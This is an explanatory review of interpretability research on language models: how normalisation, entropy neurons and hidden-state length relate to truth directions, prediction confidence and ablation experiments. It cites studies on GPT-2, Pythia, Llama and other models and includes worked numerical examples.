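With learned attention, training only on true sequences also no longer produced a truth direction. One still appeared when 99.9% of the sequences were true, though later in training. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on true sequences learns to attend to the second subject alone, so the first pair never enters the state. The small model couldn't do this because its attention was fixed.

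### Tests on natural language and pretrained models

To move closer to real language, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, with feed-forward networks and up to nine layers, on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They paired the statements so that both were true or both were false, and 99% of the pairs were true. The models again memorised the facts first and developed a truth direction later. By the end of training, a probe on the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly. This shows that the training data can produce a truth direction in a fuller architecture, but not that normalisation creates it, because a feed-forward network could also compare a subject with an attribute.

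The tests on Llama-3-8B concern the hypothesis about text more than the mechanism. The model had to complete statements about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was on average about 4.6 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. Ravfogel and colleagues took the difference between the average states for true and false statements at layer 11 and added three times this difference to the model's states. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false statements. The model's predictions therefore respond to this direction, but the experiment doesn't show how the direction arises.

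Ravfogel and colleagues tested the training phases in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They gave the model sequences of four CounterFact statements, with the first three either all true or all false. They measured how often it completed the last statement correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false statements than after true ones (as a difference in entropy), and how well a probe could distinguish the two contexts.

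| Training step | Correct completions | Extra entropy after false statements | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The two phases overlap in Pythia. The truth signal and the extra uncertainty both grow gradually while the model is still learning facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. They found no evidence that normalisation itself makes true and false statements linearly separable in Pythia, where the signal grew gradually across many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction and expect large models to use others as well.

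### How far the mechanism might apply to large models

In the small model, "true" means that an attribute matches the one the model has stored, which is the one it saw most often in training. If a popular misconception were the most common attribute for a subject, the same cancellation would mark it as true. Truth is easy to pick out in the artificial data because false attributes are random, so no single error is common.

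Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, used training data that contained each mathematical problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so that neither was more frequent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability shared between it and all possible errors. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would give it 50%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the correct solution's share was 48.8%, so the model showed no preference for it. The model did prefer correct solutions to errors from one other consistent rule, for reasons that remain unclear. The study measured output probabilities, not hidden states, but its results suggest that a truth direction built on stored answers would be least reliable for consistent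 falsehoods.

The theorems also depend on the small model's limited computation before normalisation. At that point, the subject and attribute contribute separately to the state, so a linear probe fails. In a large model, feed-forward networks can combine the two, and attention can weight one token differently depending on another, so a truth direction can form without normalisation.

The fully trained artificial models are post-norm, so normalisation changes the residual stream itself. If normalisation created a truth direction in a pre-norm model, the direction would be absent from the residual stream until a sublayer wrote it back, so probing only the stream might not reveal that normalisation had created it.

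*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives some evidence about where the signal arises in 14 pretrained models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The probes read the state at the full stop after each statement, so the final token was the same for true and false versions. In every model, at the layer where the stream best separated true from false statements, attention's contribution separated them better than the feed-forward network's did (AUROC 0.887 against 0.814 in Llama-3.2-3B). Attention also brings subject and attribute together in the small model, but its output there isn't linearly separable until normalisation has acted on it, whereas in the pretrained models it was already separable. These measurements can't rule out that attention in the pretrained models copied a signal created by an earlier normalisation step, as in the three-layer artificial models.

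Vicidomini also rescaled the differences between true and false states to equal length before finding the truth direction. In four models, the direction hardly changed (cosine similarity of at least 0.966), so it doesn't depend on a few pairs with unusually large differences. The test doesn't show whether the true and false states themselves differ in length, as the cancellation mechanism predicts.

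The artificial data contain no negated statements, which a detector that only checked whether subject and attribute match would get wrong. It would treat "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, because the subject and attribute still match. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of error in early layers. Probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost all negated statements. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. Early layers may therefore contain something like a match detector, produced by either normalisation or a feed-forward network, but handling negation needs further computation that the small model doesn't have.

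## Experiments that alter or remove the final normalisation

The evidence that normalisation can create a truth direction comes from small models trained on artificial data. In pretrained language models, researchers have changed the state that enters the final normalisation, frozen the number it divides by, or removed the step altogether. The results show that some models use this step to adjust how confident their next-token predictions are. These experiments didn't test whether the model can tell that an answer is right.

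### How entropy neurons work

Each neuron in a feed-forward network computes one number, its activation. It multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. The last layer of GPT-2 contains a few neurons whose output weights are unusually large but barely affect the logits. Training penalises large weights, so weights that do nothing should shrink. Gurnee and colleagues named these neurons "entropy neurons" in 2024, after finding that they strongly affect the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

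Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced this effect to the final normalisation. When such a neuron becomes more active, the following happens:

1. The neuron adds a long vector to the final state.
2. Almost all of that vector lies in the unembedding's effective null space, so it contributes very little to any logit.
3. The vector still makes the state longer.
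4. The final normalisation divides the whole state by its new, larger size, which shrinks every other component by the same factor.
5. The differences between logits shrink, so the probabilities become more even, while the order of the tokens stays almost the same.

Suppose that only two tokens are plausible, that the final state has length 10, and that the favoured token's logit is 4 higher than the other's. A neuron then adds a null-space component of length 10, at right angles to the rest:

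| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the final state | 10 | 14.1 |
| Null-space component divided by length | 0 | 0.71 |
| Gap between the logits | 4 | 2.83 |
| Probability of the favoured token | 0.982 | 0.944 |
| Entropy | 0.13 bits | 0.31 bits |

The neuron affects confidence only by adding length to the state in a new direction, which here makes the prediction less confident. A neuron could also raise confidence by cancelling a component already in the null space and so shortening the state.

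The example also shows why a model might learn to do this. The training loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The neuron raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.06 if the favoured token is correct, and lowers it from 4.02 to 2.89 if the other token is correct. It therefore reduces the average loss if the favoured token is wrong more than about 3.4% of the time.

### The effective null space

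Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find the null space. This method splits the hidden state into perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, the factor by which the unembedding stretches it. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th. The output weights of the six entropy neurons they studied pointed almost entirely along these last few directions.

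Part of the reason may be dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero. Two versions of Pythia-160M differ only in whether training used dropout on the residual stream. The one with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages redundancy in the unembedding, which leaves some directions unused.

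The word "effective" matters because a direction's influence on the logits depends on its singular value multiplied by the size of the component along it, so a large enough component can have an effect even when the singular value is tiny. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that these directions are important. It computes them with the normalisation's divisor held fixed, so they capture direct effects on the logits but not effects through rescaling.

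Like any signal in the null space, the neuron's contribution survives normalisation. In the example, a linear probe could detect it as a component of 0.71 instead of 0. It couldn't be identified from the logits, because a gap of 2.83 between them could equally come from a state with weaker evidence for the favoured token and nothing in the null space. The final hidden state can therefore contain information, missing from the output, about why a prediction is uncertain.

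### Measuring the role of normalisation

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing a neuron's activation with its average over many texts, a procedure called mean ablation. They calculated the result in two ways:

- The total effect is the average absolute change in loss when the final normalisation recomputes its divisor from the altered state.
- The direct effect is the same quantity when the divisor keeps its original value.

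If a neuron acts directly on the logits, its total effect should be about equal to its direct effect, which is measured with the normalisation's divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor should remove most of the effect if the neuron instead acts by changing the hidden state's length. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. The difference was large for the six entropy neurons, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

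The same analysis found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2-7B. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-7B, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma. The null-space account is therefore incomplete for the Pythia models and Gemma, where most of the effect reached the output without a change in the divisor. All of these models are small and old by current standards, and larger ones may differ.

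### A case study with repeated text

The most detailed evidence of what activates these neurons comes from repeated text. When a passage occurs twice, a model can predict the second copy using attention heads called induction heads, which look up what came next in the first. These predictions become very confident.

Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of web text and repeated them once. During the second copy, the average activation of four of GPT-2 Small's six entropy neurons changed substantially. They then held individual neurons to their average activation from the first copy. Doing this to neuron 2378, the most influential, reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model less confident. Entropy is already low in repeated text, so the absolute change may be small. Intervening on two other neurons slightly raised the entropy. In natural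 text with repeated phrases of six tokens, restraining neuron 2378 reduced entropy by up to 20%.

They also traced the neuron's activity back to the induction heads. During the second copy, its average activation was about 9. When they forced the most important induction head to attend only to the first token, where such heads attend when they have nothing to copy, the activation fell to roughly 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output over repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. This average preserves the general signal that text is repeating but removes information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to repetition itself.

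*Context Copying Modulation* (2025), one of the later papers on this link, examines whether entropy neurons help regulate copying when the text a model reads conflicts with the information it has stored.

### Confident predictions and correct answers

Repetition has little to do with truth. If a text states twice that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, "Rome" is the correct next token the second time, and a model should predict it confidently. A neuron that responds to repetition would respond to this false statement as it would to a repeated true one.

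Next-token entropy also depends on wording. A model asked for the capital of Australia could begin with "Canberra", "The" or "It", so entropy may be high even if all the likely responses name Canberra. Entropy can also be low when the answer is wrong, since a model that has learned a common misconception could put nearly all its probability on "Sydney".

Some of the results for ordinary text look closer to error detection. In one example, GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes". Neuron 2378 was active and reduced the loss. Across many tokens, the neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses on confident mistakes. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2-7B had a similar effect.

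This pattern doesn't show that the neurons detect mistakes. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is confidently wrong, as in the two-token example, even if the neuron is equally active in both cases. To demonstrate error detection, an experiment would have to find that the neuron is more active on wrong predictions than on right ones made with the same initial confidence. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence, and they leave question answering to future work.

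### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by moving its predictions towards the overall token frequencies in its training data. Pythia-410M's predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies when their entropy is high. Stolfo and colleagues found "token frequency neurons" in its last layer that move predictions towards or away from these frequencies. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

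To identify these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once while keeping the part of the logits that follows token frequency unchanged. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, about 60% of the effect of the strongest such neurons disappeared in the second case. Unexpectedly, one neuron in Pythia-410M made predictions less confident by suppressing common tokens. The researchers suggest that the model overpredicts common tokens on average, so it has to suppress them to get closer to their true frequencies.

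Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons act on the logits directly and don't need the final normalisation. Later work has looked more closely at the direction they write to:

- *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes the token frequencies as a direction encoded in the unembedding. In none of the models it examines does a single coordinate of the final state dominate this direction, so the neurons adjust the model's reliance on frequency but don't store the frequencies themselves.
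- *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that removing the last layer's outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with extreme values, makes a model predict common tokens less often and rare ones more often.
- *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that a small group of neurons with a strong influence on rare tokens emerges during the training of Pythia models.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) found that preventing models from writing to the token frequency direction didn't make them rely less on their prior expectations. The direction therefore isn't a general control for how much a model relies on what is common.

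### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

If a model needs normalisation to regulate its confidence, removing normalisation should noticeably damage the model. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the divisor in each of GPT-2 Small's normalisation steps with a constant, its average over a sample of text. Replacing every divisor at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing them one step at a time, with further training in between, worked after about 500 million tokens.

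The best model without normalisation had a loss of 3.000 on held-out web text, compared with 2.966 for a control that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, it scored 29.5% and the control scored 30.0%. On a broader collection of text, the difference in loss was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

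Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. These are their losses on held-out web text, again with controls that had the same amount of extra training:

| Model | Control with normalisation | Without normalisation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
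| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

More training didn't close the gap, so normalisation seems to give a small but lasting benefit. Next-token prediction doesn't depend heavily on dividing each state by its own size, at least in these models.

On one large text collection, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a normal median loss of 1.09 but an average loss of 130. The high average came from three samples containing characters or combinations of characters that were missing from the fine-tuning data, where the loss on single tokens was in the millions. Without normalisation to limit its size, an unusually large hidden state can produce enormous logits and an extremely confident prediction.

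Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a penalty that pushed the final states of different tokens towards the same length. The resulting models show that GPT-2 can work well with little variation in length. Because the penalty suppressed that variation, the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-2 would use length as a confidence signal if length were free to vary.

Removing normalisation also kept the first token's state much shorter. In GPT-2 Medium, its length grew to about 3,600 with normalisation, close to ten times that of other tokens, but stayed between about 300 and 500 without it. This difference appeared even in runs without the penalty, which suggests that the extreme length depends on normalisation. Attention was less affected, with the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falling from 55% to 45%.

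### What happened to calibration and to the entropy neurons

GPT-2 Medium became more confident without normalisation. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The altered model had extra training that the original did not, which may account for part of the change.

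In GPT-2 XL, entropy was 2.396 in the original model, 2.381 without normalisation, and 2.358 in the control that kept it. The model without normalisation was therefore slightly less confident than the control, but its calibration error was slightly higher, at 0.025 compared with 0.022 for both of the others.

Baroni and colleagues found the same entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing normalisation, with the same large output weights and the same small influence on the logits. In the original model, ablating the top three together lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the model without normalisation, ablating them changed neither. The proposed mechanism predicts this result, because a component that the unembedding maps to zero can affect the output only through the normalisation divisor. The fine-tuned control showed a weaker effect than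 the original, so fine-tuning alone reduced the neurons' influence. GPT-2 XL was an exception, but the paper is unclear about the direction of its effect.

When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three of these neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy fell to about 2.785, the same level as in the model without normalisation, but a difference in loss of about 0.06 remained between the two. Disabling the neurons could therefore explain the average confidence of the model without normalisation, but not where its predictions became worse.

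The neurons' weights survived after their effect had gone, so weights alone can't show whether an entropy neuron still has its effect. Researchers often identify entropy neurons from weights alone, however. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) did this to investigate why models differ in confidence before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It selected ten neurons from the last layer of each model, found a large overlap, and concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. The overlap makes it unlikely that post-training builds a new set of these neurons, but the same neurons could be more or less active afterwards, and comparing their weights wouldn't reveal this.

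### How rescaling distorts ablation experiments

Rescaling by the final normalisation affects any experiment that removes part of a model and measures the change in output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied cases where removing an attention head changes the output less than the head's contribution would suggest. Later layers sometimes compensate for the missing head, but the final normalisation can also compensate, even if no layer changes its behaviour.

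Let S be the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards. If nothing else responds to the ablation, the logit of the correct token changes by:

```
change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution
```

Suppose the original logit is 15 above the average over all tokens, and the head contributes 0.5 of that. If removing the head makes the state about 2% shorter, so that S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution, because normalisation scales up everything that remains.

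Removing a component's output usually shortens the hidden state, because different parts of a model often push in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda examined one late head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct logit. When they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, the normalisation's divisor fell for 91% of these tokens. It fell for 99% when they used the head's average output, and for all of them when they used zero. Across models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's contribution in many layers, but they treat this figure as rough because the amount varies greatly between tokens. RMSNorm has the same effect.

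A common shortcut for estimating a component's effect on the logits treats the normalisation divisor as fixed, which also causes errors. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the result of subtracting each attention head's output from the final state and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average effect, compared with zero in their model without normalisation.

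The same problem arises when researchers delete a supposed truth or confidence direction from the final state to test whether the model uses it. In the two-token example, deleting the null-space component raises the favoured token's probability from 0.944 to 0.982. Removing any other null-space component of the same length would have had the same effect, so the increase does not by itself show that the direction carries doubt. Researchers can control for this by removing an equally large component along an unrelated direction.

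Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the divisor during ablations, or at least not replacing outputs with zero. Freezing prevents the false impression in the example, but would also make entropy neurons appear to do almost nothing, since they act mainly through the divisor. Running each ablation twice, once with the divisor free and once with it frozen, as Stolfo and colleagues did, separates a component's direct contribution to the logits from its effect through the state's length.

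## Reading a state's length against reading its direction

Entropy neurons show that a model can use the length of its final state to adjust the confidence of its predictions. Researchers can test whether length also indicates that a statement is true or an answer is right by comparing a probe on the length alone with one on states scaled to length 1.

### Separate probes for length and direction

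Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, made this comparison in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each model and dataset they trained three linear probes, one on the original hidden state h, one on h/||h||, and one on the single number ||h||. One dataset was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions and come with true and false answers. The others label the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and the toxicity of online comments (CivilComments). These are the accuracies, averaged over the seven models:

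| Dataset | Original state | State scaled to length 1 | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Scaling the states changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in each of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy from length alone ranged from 45.2% to 57.9%, where guessing gives about 50%. On TruthfulQA it was above 50% in all seven models, which might be a weak signal. But all seven received the same questions and answers, so a difference in wording between true and false answers could have affected them in the same way.

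In the Llama and Qwen models, there was little variation in length for scaling to remove. Three quarters of the way through the network, the standard deviation of the lengths at the last prompt token was only 6–9% of their mean. Gemma-2-9B is a better test because its figure was 53%. Its probe on TruthfulQA scored 57.6% on the original states and 58.4% on the scaled ones, and on the other datasets its score fell by less than one point. However, Gemma's probes were the least accurate on every dataset, so they had less accuracy to lose.

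None of the study's probes received the direction and the length together, and a linear probe on the original state can't compute the length. Adding ||h|| as an extra input to the probe on scaled states would show whether length adds anything to direction. A linear probe on length alone has only one threshold, so it would miss a pattern in which both very short and very long states went with false statements. The TruthfulQA labels describe answers supplied by the dataset, so the result concerns the truth claim and provides little evidence about whether length reveals that the model's own answer is wrong.

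### What length does during steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states while it runs, usually by adding a multiple of a direction associated with a concept such as truthfulness. The addition changes both the direction and the length of a state. To separate the two effects, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each state until its cosine similarity with the concept direction reached a chosen value, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They measured the damage with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows how many times higher perplexity was than in the unaltered model:

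| Cosine similarity with the concept | Length × 0.9 | Length × 1.0 | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

Strong steering did less damage when the states were longer. The choice of length changed performance on the steered task by at most 2.5 percentage points. Even with the largest improvement, perplexity was 83.5 times its normal level, so the model was still badly damaged.

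These figures help explain why plain addition did less damage than rotation at a fixed length. If a state starts at right angles to the concept direction, adding enough of that direction to reach a cosine similarity of 0.5 makes the state 1.15 times as long. Reaching 0.7 makes it 1.4 times as long.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more room for information other than the steered concept. This explanation is incomplete, because the next sublayer receives the same normalised copy whatever the state's length. But a longer state changes direction less when later layers add to the stream, so it may be less affected by layers that respond badly to unusual input, though the experiments don't test this.

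### The lengths of attention-head outputs

Some other studies do find useful signals in length, though not always in the length of the hidden state. Ho, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *NoVo*, measured the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. Their method, Norm Voting, answers multiple-choice questions as follows:

1. Run the model on the question followed by each option, and record the length of every head's output at the last token.
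2. On 30 sample questions with known answers, check how often each head's longest output marks the right option, and how often its shortest does.
3. Keep the most accurate 15% or so of heads, and note for each whether long or short means right.
4. On new questions, let each of these heads vote for an option.

On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy was 53.9% when its most probable option was taken as the answer, and 78.1% with Norm Voting. Llama2-7B's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 69.2%. The sample questions came from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so the method wasn't fitted to TruthfulQA. However, picking the most probable option is a weak baseline on this benchmark because popular misconceptions are common in text.

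Results elsewhere were mixed. Mistral's score rose from 31.5% to 66.1% on QASC, another set of science questions, but fell from 75.3% to 63.4% on HellaSwag. Llama2-7B's score fell from 77.0% to 71.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

This is compatible with the near-chance result for length because an attention head in these models receives only normalised states. If the head's output is longer for a true option, its input states must already have differed in direction. Norm Voting is therefore evidence that information about truth survives normalisation, at least on the datasets where it works.

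The length of an attention head's output can also depend on how widely the head attends. The output is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens so far. If two such vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, attending to only one gives an output of length 1, while attending equally to both gives an output of length 0.71. A longer output usually changes the residual stream's direction more, so later layers can detect the difference.

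### Length and reasoning

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, studied the length of the hidden state. They ran Qwen3 and LLaMA3 models on the same prompts with and without step-by-step thinking, and used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with reasoning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a sum of many features, with only a few active at a time. The reasoning features became much more active in about the last quarter of the layers, and the hidden states became longer there too. The correlation between length and the activity of these features was 0.84 to 0.88 in the four models for which the paper gives figures.

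They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the length of the state bounds the strength of the reasoning features. The main assumption in *The Tell-Tale Norm* is that the average states have this form:

```
thinking:      h = base + reasoning
not thinking:  h = base + small noise
```

The reasoning part is almost at right angles to the base. If the base has length 100 and the reasoning part has length 50, the state grows from 100 to about 112 when the model reasons. Any other addition at right angles to the base would also lengthen the state, so the theorem doesn't show that greater length is specific to reasoning.

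On the same assumptions, the signal survives normalisation because the base acts as a reference component. Dividing the state by its length gives a base component of 0.89 with reasoning and about 1 without it, and a reasoning component of 0.45 with reasoning and about 0 without it. A linear probe could read the reasoning component directly, but length is a convenient summary of the change because computing it requires no training.

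Zhang and colleagues cite as causal evidence an experiment on Qwen3-14B in which suppressing the tokens with the longest states made performance collapse, while suppressing randomly chosen tokens did little harm. This shows that the model depends on those tokens, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because tokens with long states may differ from others in many ways. The first token often has a long state, for example, and Sun and colleagues had already shown that zeroing its massive activations ruins LLaMA2-7B. A test of length would change only the length of each state and keep its direction.

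Zhang and colleagues also use hidden-state length to choose among several responses to the same question, and report that this improves reasoning performance. Of their results, this comes closest to showing that length predicts whether a model's own answer is right. But a score that combines state lengths across a whole response could also depend on how many tokens the response contains or how much reasoning it includes. They also find that state length varies with the subject and difficulty of the task, so across many questions it could reflect difficulty.

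### Unfamiliar prompts and conflicting sources

In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) looked for geometric signs of hallucination in GPT-2 Small. Korun used 15 prompts of each of three kinds. Some gave almost no context, such as "It is". Some were ambiguous, such as "The bank announced record levels of". The rest combined technical terms in ways the model had probably never encountered, such as "Applying Khovanov homology to categorified quantum groups". The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

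The last-layer states had an average length of 237.3 for the unfamiliar prompts, 245.8 for those with little context and 243.6 for the ambiguous ones. The unfamiliar prompts had the lowest average in 19 of the 20 runs, but the difference was statistically significant in only four runs against the prompts with little context and three against the ambiguous prompts.

All 19 runs used the same 45 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. They show the result doesn't depend on the random choice of tokens, but different prompts might give a different result. The median effect size corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64 for telling an unfamiliar prompt from one with little context by the average length of its hidden states. Korun estimates that 30 prompts of each kind would usually be enough to detect such an effect, but a standard approximation for the test gives about 70 of each kind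 for an 80% chance of significance.

Korun interprets the shorter states as lower internal confidence, but didn't check whether the continuations were false. The unfamiliar prompts also contained rare words, which might shorten the states for other reasons. Treating tokens as independent exaggerates the evidence, because tokens from the same continuation resemble each other. One measure of direction differed significantly between ambiguous and unfamiliar prompts in 80% of runs when Korun counted every token separately, but in only 5% when each prompt counted once.

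Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B passages that contradicted what the models had memorised. They compared the hidden states when the model followed the passage with those when it kept its memorised answer. The two groups didn't differ significantly in ordinary length or in L1 length, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Probes could still predict which source the model would use, with the best results around layer 16 or 17.

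The groups also differed in how evenly the states' magnitude was spread across coordinates. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0), for instance, both have length 2, but the second has only one nonzero coordinate. In Llama3-8B, states between layers 20 and 30 were more concentrated in a few coordinates when the model followed the passage. Zhao and colleagues used three measures of concentration, none of which changes when the whole state is rescaled. They therefore found a difference in direction, which dividing by the length doesn't remove.

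### Why these results are compatible

The studies measured different vectors and compared different groups:

| Study | Vector | Groups compared | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aparin and Gaintseva | Residual stream | True and false answers, and texts that differ in sentiment or toxicity | Close to chance |
| Ho and colleagues | Outputs of selected attention heads | Options for the same question | Better choices on most datasets |
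| Zhang and colleagues | Hidden states, especially in late layers | Thinking and not thinking | Longer when thinking |
| Korun | Last-layer state | Unfamiliar and other prompts | About 3% shorter for unfamiliar prompts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Residual stream | Following the passage and following memory | No significant difference |

A probe that reads only length can also be nearly useless even when the average lengths really do differ. Suppose two groups differ by 3% in average length, as in Korun's study, and the standard deviation within each group is 7%, which is typical of the Llama and Qwen models at the last prompt token. If the lengths are normally distributed, the best threshold classifies only about 58% of states correctly, which is close to the best result Aparin and Gaintseva found for length alone.

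The variation in length also depends on which tokens are included. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all prompt tokens in the Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the length was 126–479% of the mean, mainly because the first token's hidden state can be extremely long. For generated tokens, it was 11–16% in the versions of these models trained to follow instructions, but 90% in Llama-3.1-8B without that training. A comparison that includes the first token more often in one group than in the other could easily produce a large difference in length that has nothing to do with truth or confidence.

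Longer states also don't consistently indicate more confidence. Zhang and colleagues associate long states with reasoning, which a model may do most when a problem is hard, while Korun associates short states with unfamiliar material. Norm Voting allows long outputs to count for an option in some heads and against it in others.

### Before or after the final normalisation

Measurements of the last hidden state depend on whether the software records it before or after normalisation. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model outputs*, for a widely used language model library, some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it. A researcher who requests the hidden states of every layer may therefore get unnormalised states for most layers and a normalised one for the last.

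The learned gain makes the length of a normalised state depend mostly on its direction. Suppose two states are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the gain is (1, 3). RMSNorm turns them into (1.41, 0) and (0, 4.24). The second is now three times as long as the first, although both had length 5 before.

This affects how to interpret Korun's result. The paper says the states came from the last layer, using the library's option for returning hidden states, but doesn't say whether they were normalised. It describes them as the representation that produced the logits, which would fit the normalised state, because that is what the unembedding receives. If they were normalised, unfamiliar prompts produced states that pointed more towards coordinates with small gains, and the original states may not have been shorter. The library's general warning doesn't establish whether the states it returns for GPT-2 are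 normalised.

The same uncertainty applies to Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that lengths vary least after the last layer in every model they tested. If they measured the original stream, the final normalisation has relatively little variation to remove, but we would also expect low variation if the library had already normalised those states. Recording the last layer's output directly, before the final normalisation, avoids this problem.

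A reply in the forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* lists other sources of confusion. Some software counts the embedding as layer 0, which shifts every layer number by one. The state from which a model chooses a token also differs from the state it later computes at that token. In the reply's informal check on a small Qwen model, the two states pointed in only moderately similar directions.

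### Standardising features leaves the length in place

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, standardised each coordinate over a dataset, as *LUMOS* did, before training classifiers to predict whether six models had answered questions correctly. They repeated the analysis without standardising and got virtually identical performance. They suggest that the classifiers are robust to the absolute size of the values, both across coordinates and across examples.

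Standardising hidden states keeps the differences in length between examples. Suppose two states are (2, 4) and (4, 8), and the dataset has averages of (1, 2) and standard deviations of (1, 2). Subtracting the averages and dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 1) and (3, 3), which a classifier can easily tell apart. Scaling each original state to length 1 instead gives (0.45, 0.89) for both.

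This outcome was also almost inevitable because Liu and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold. Standardising moves the thresholds but keeps the examples in the same order on every coordinate, so the trees can divide them in exactly the same way. The check would give nearly the same result whether or not length carried a signal.

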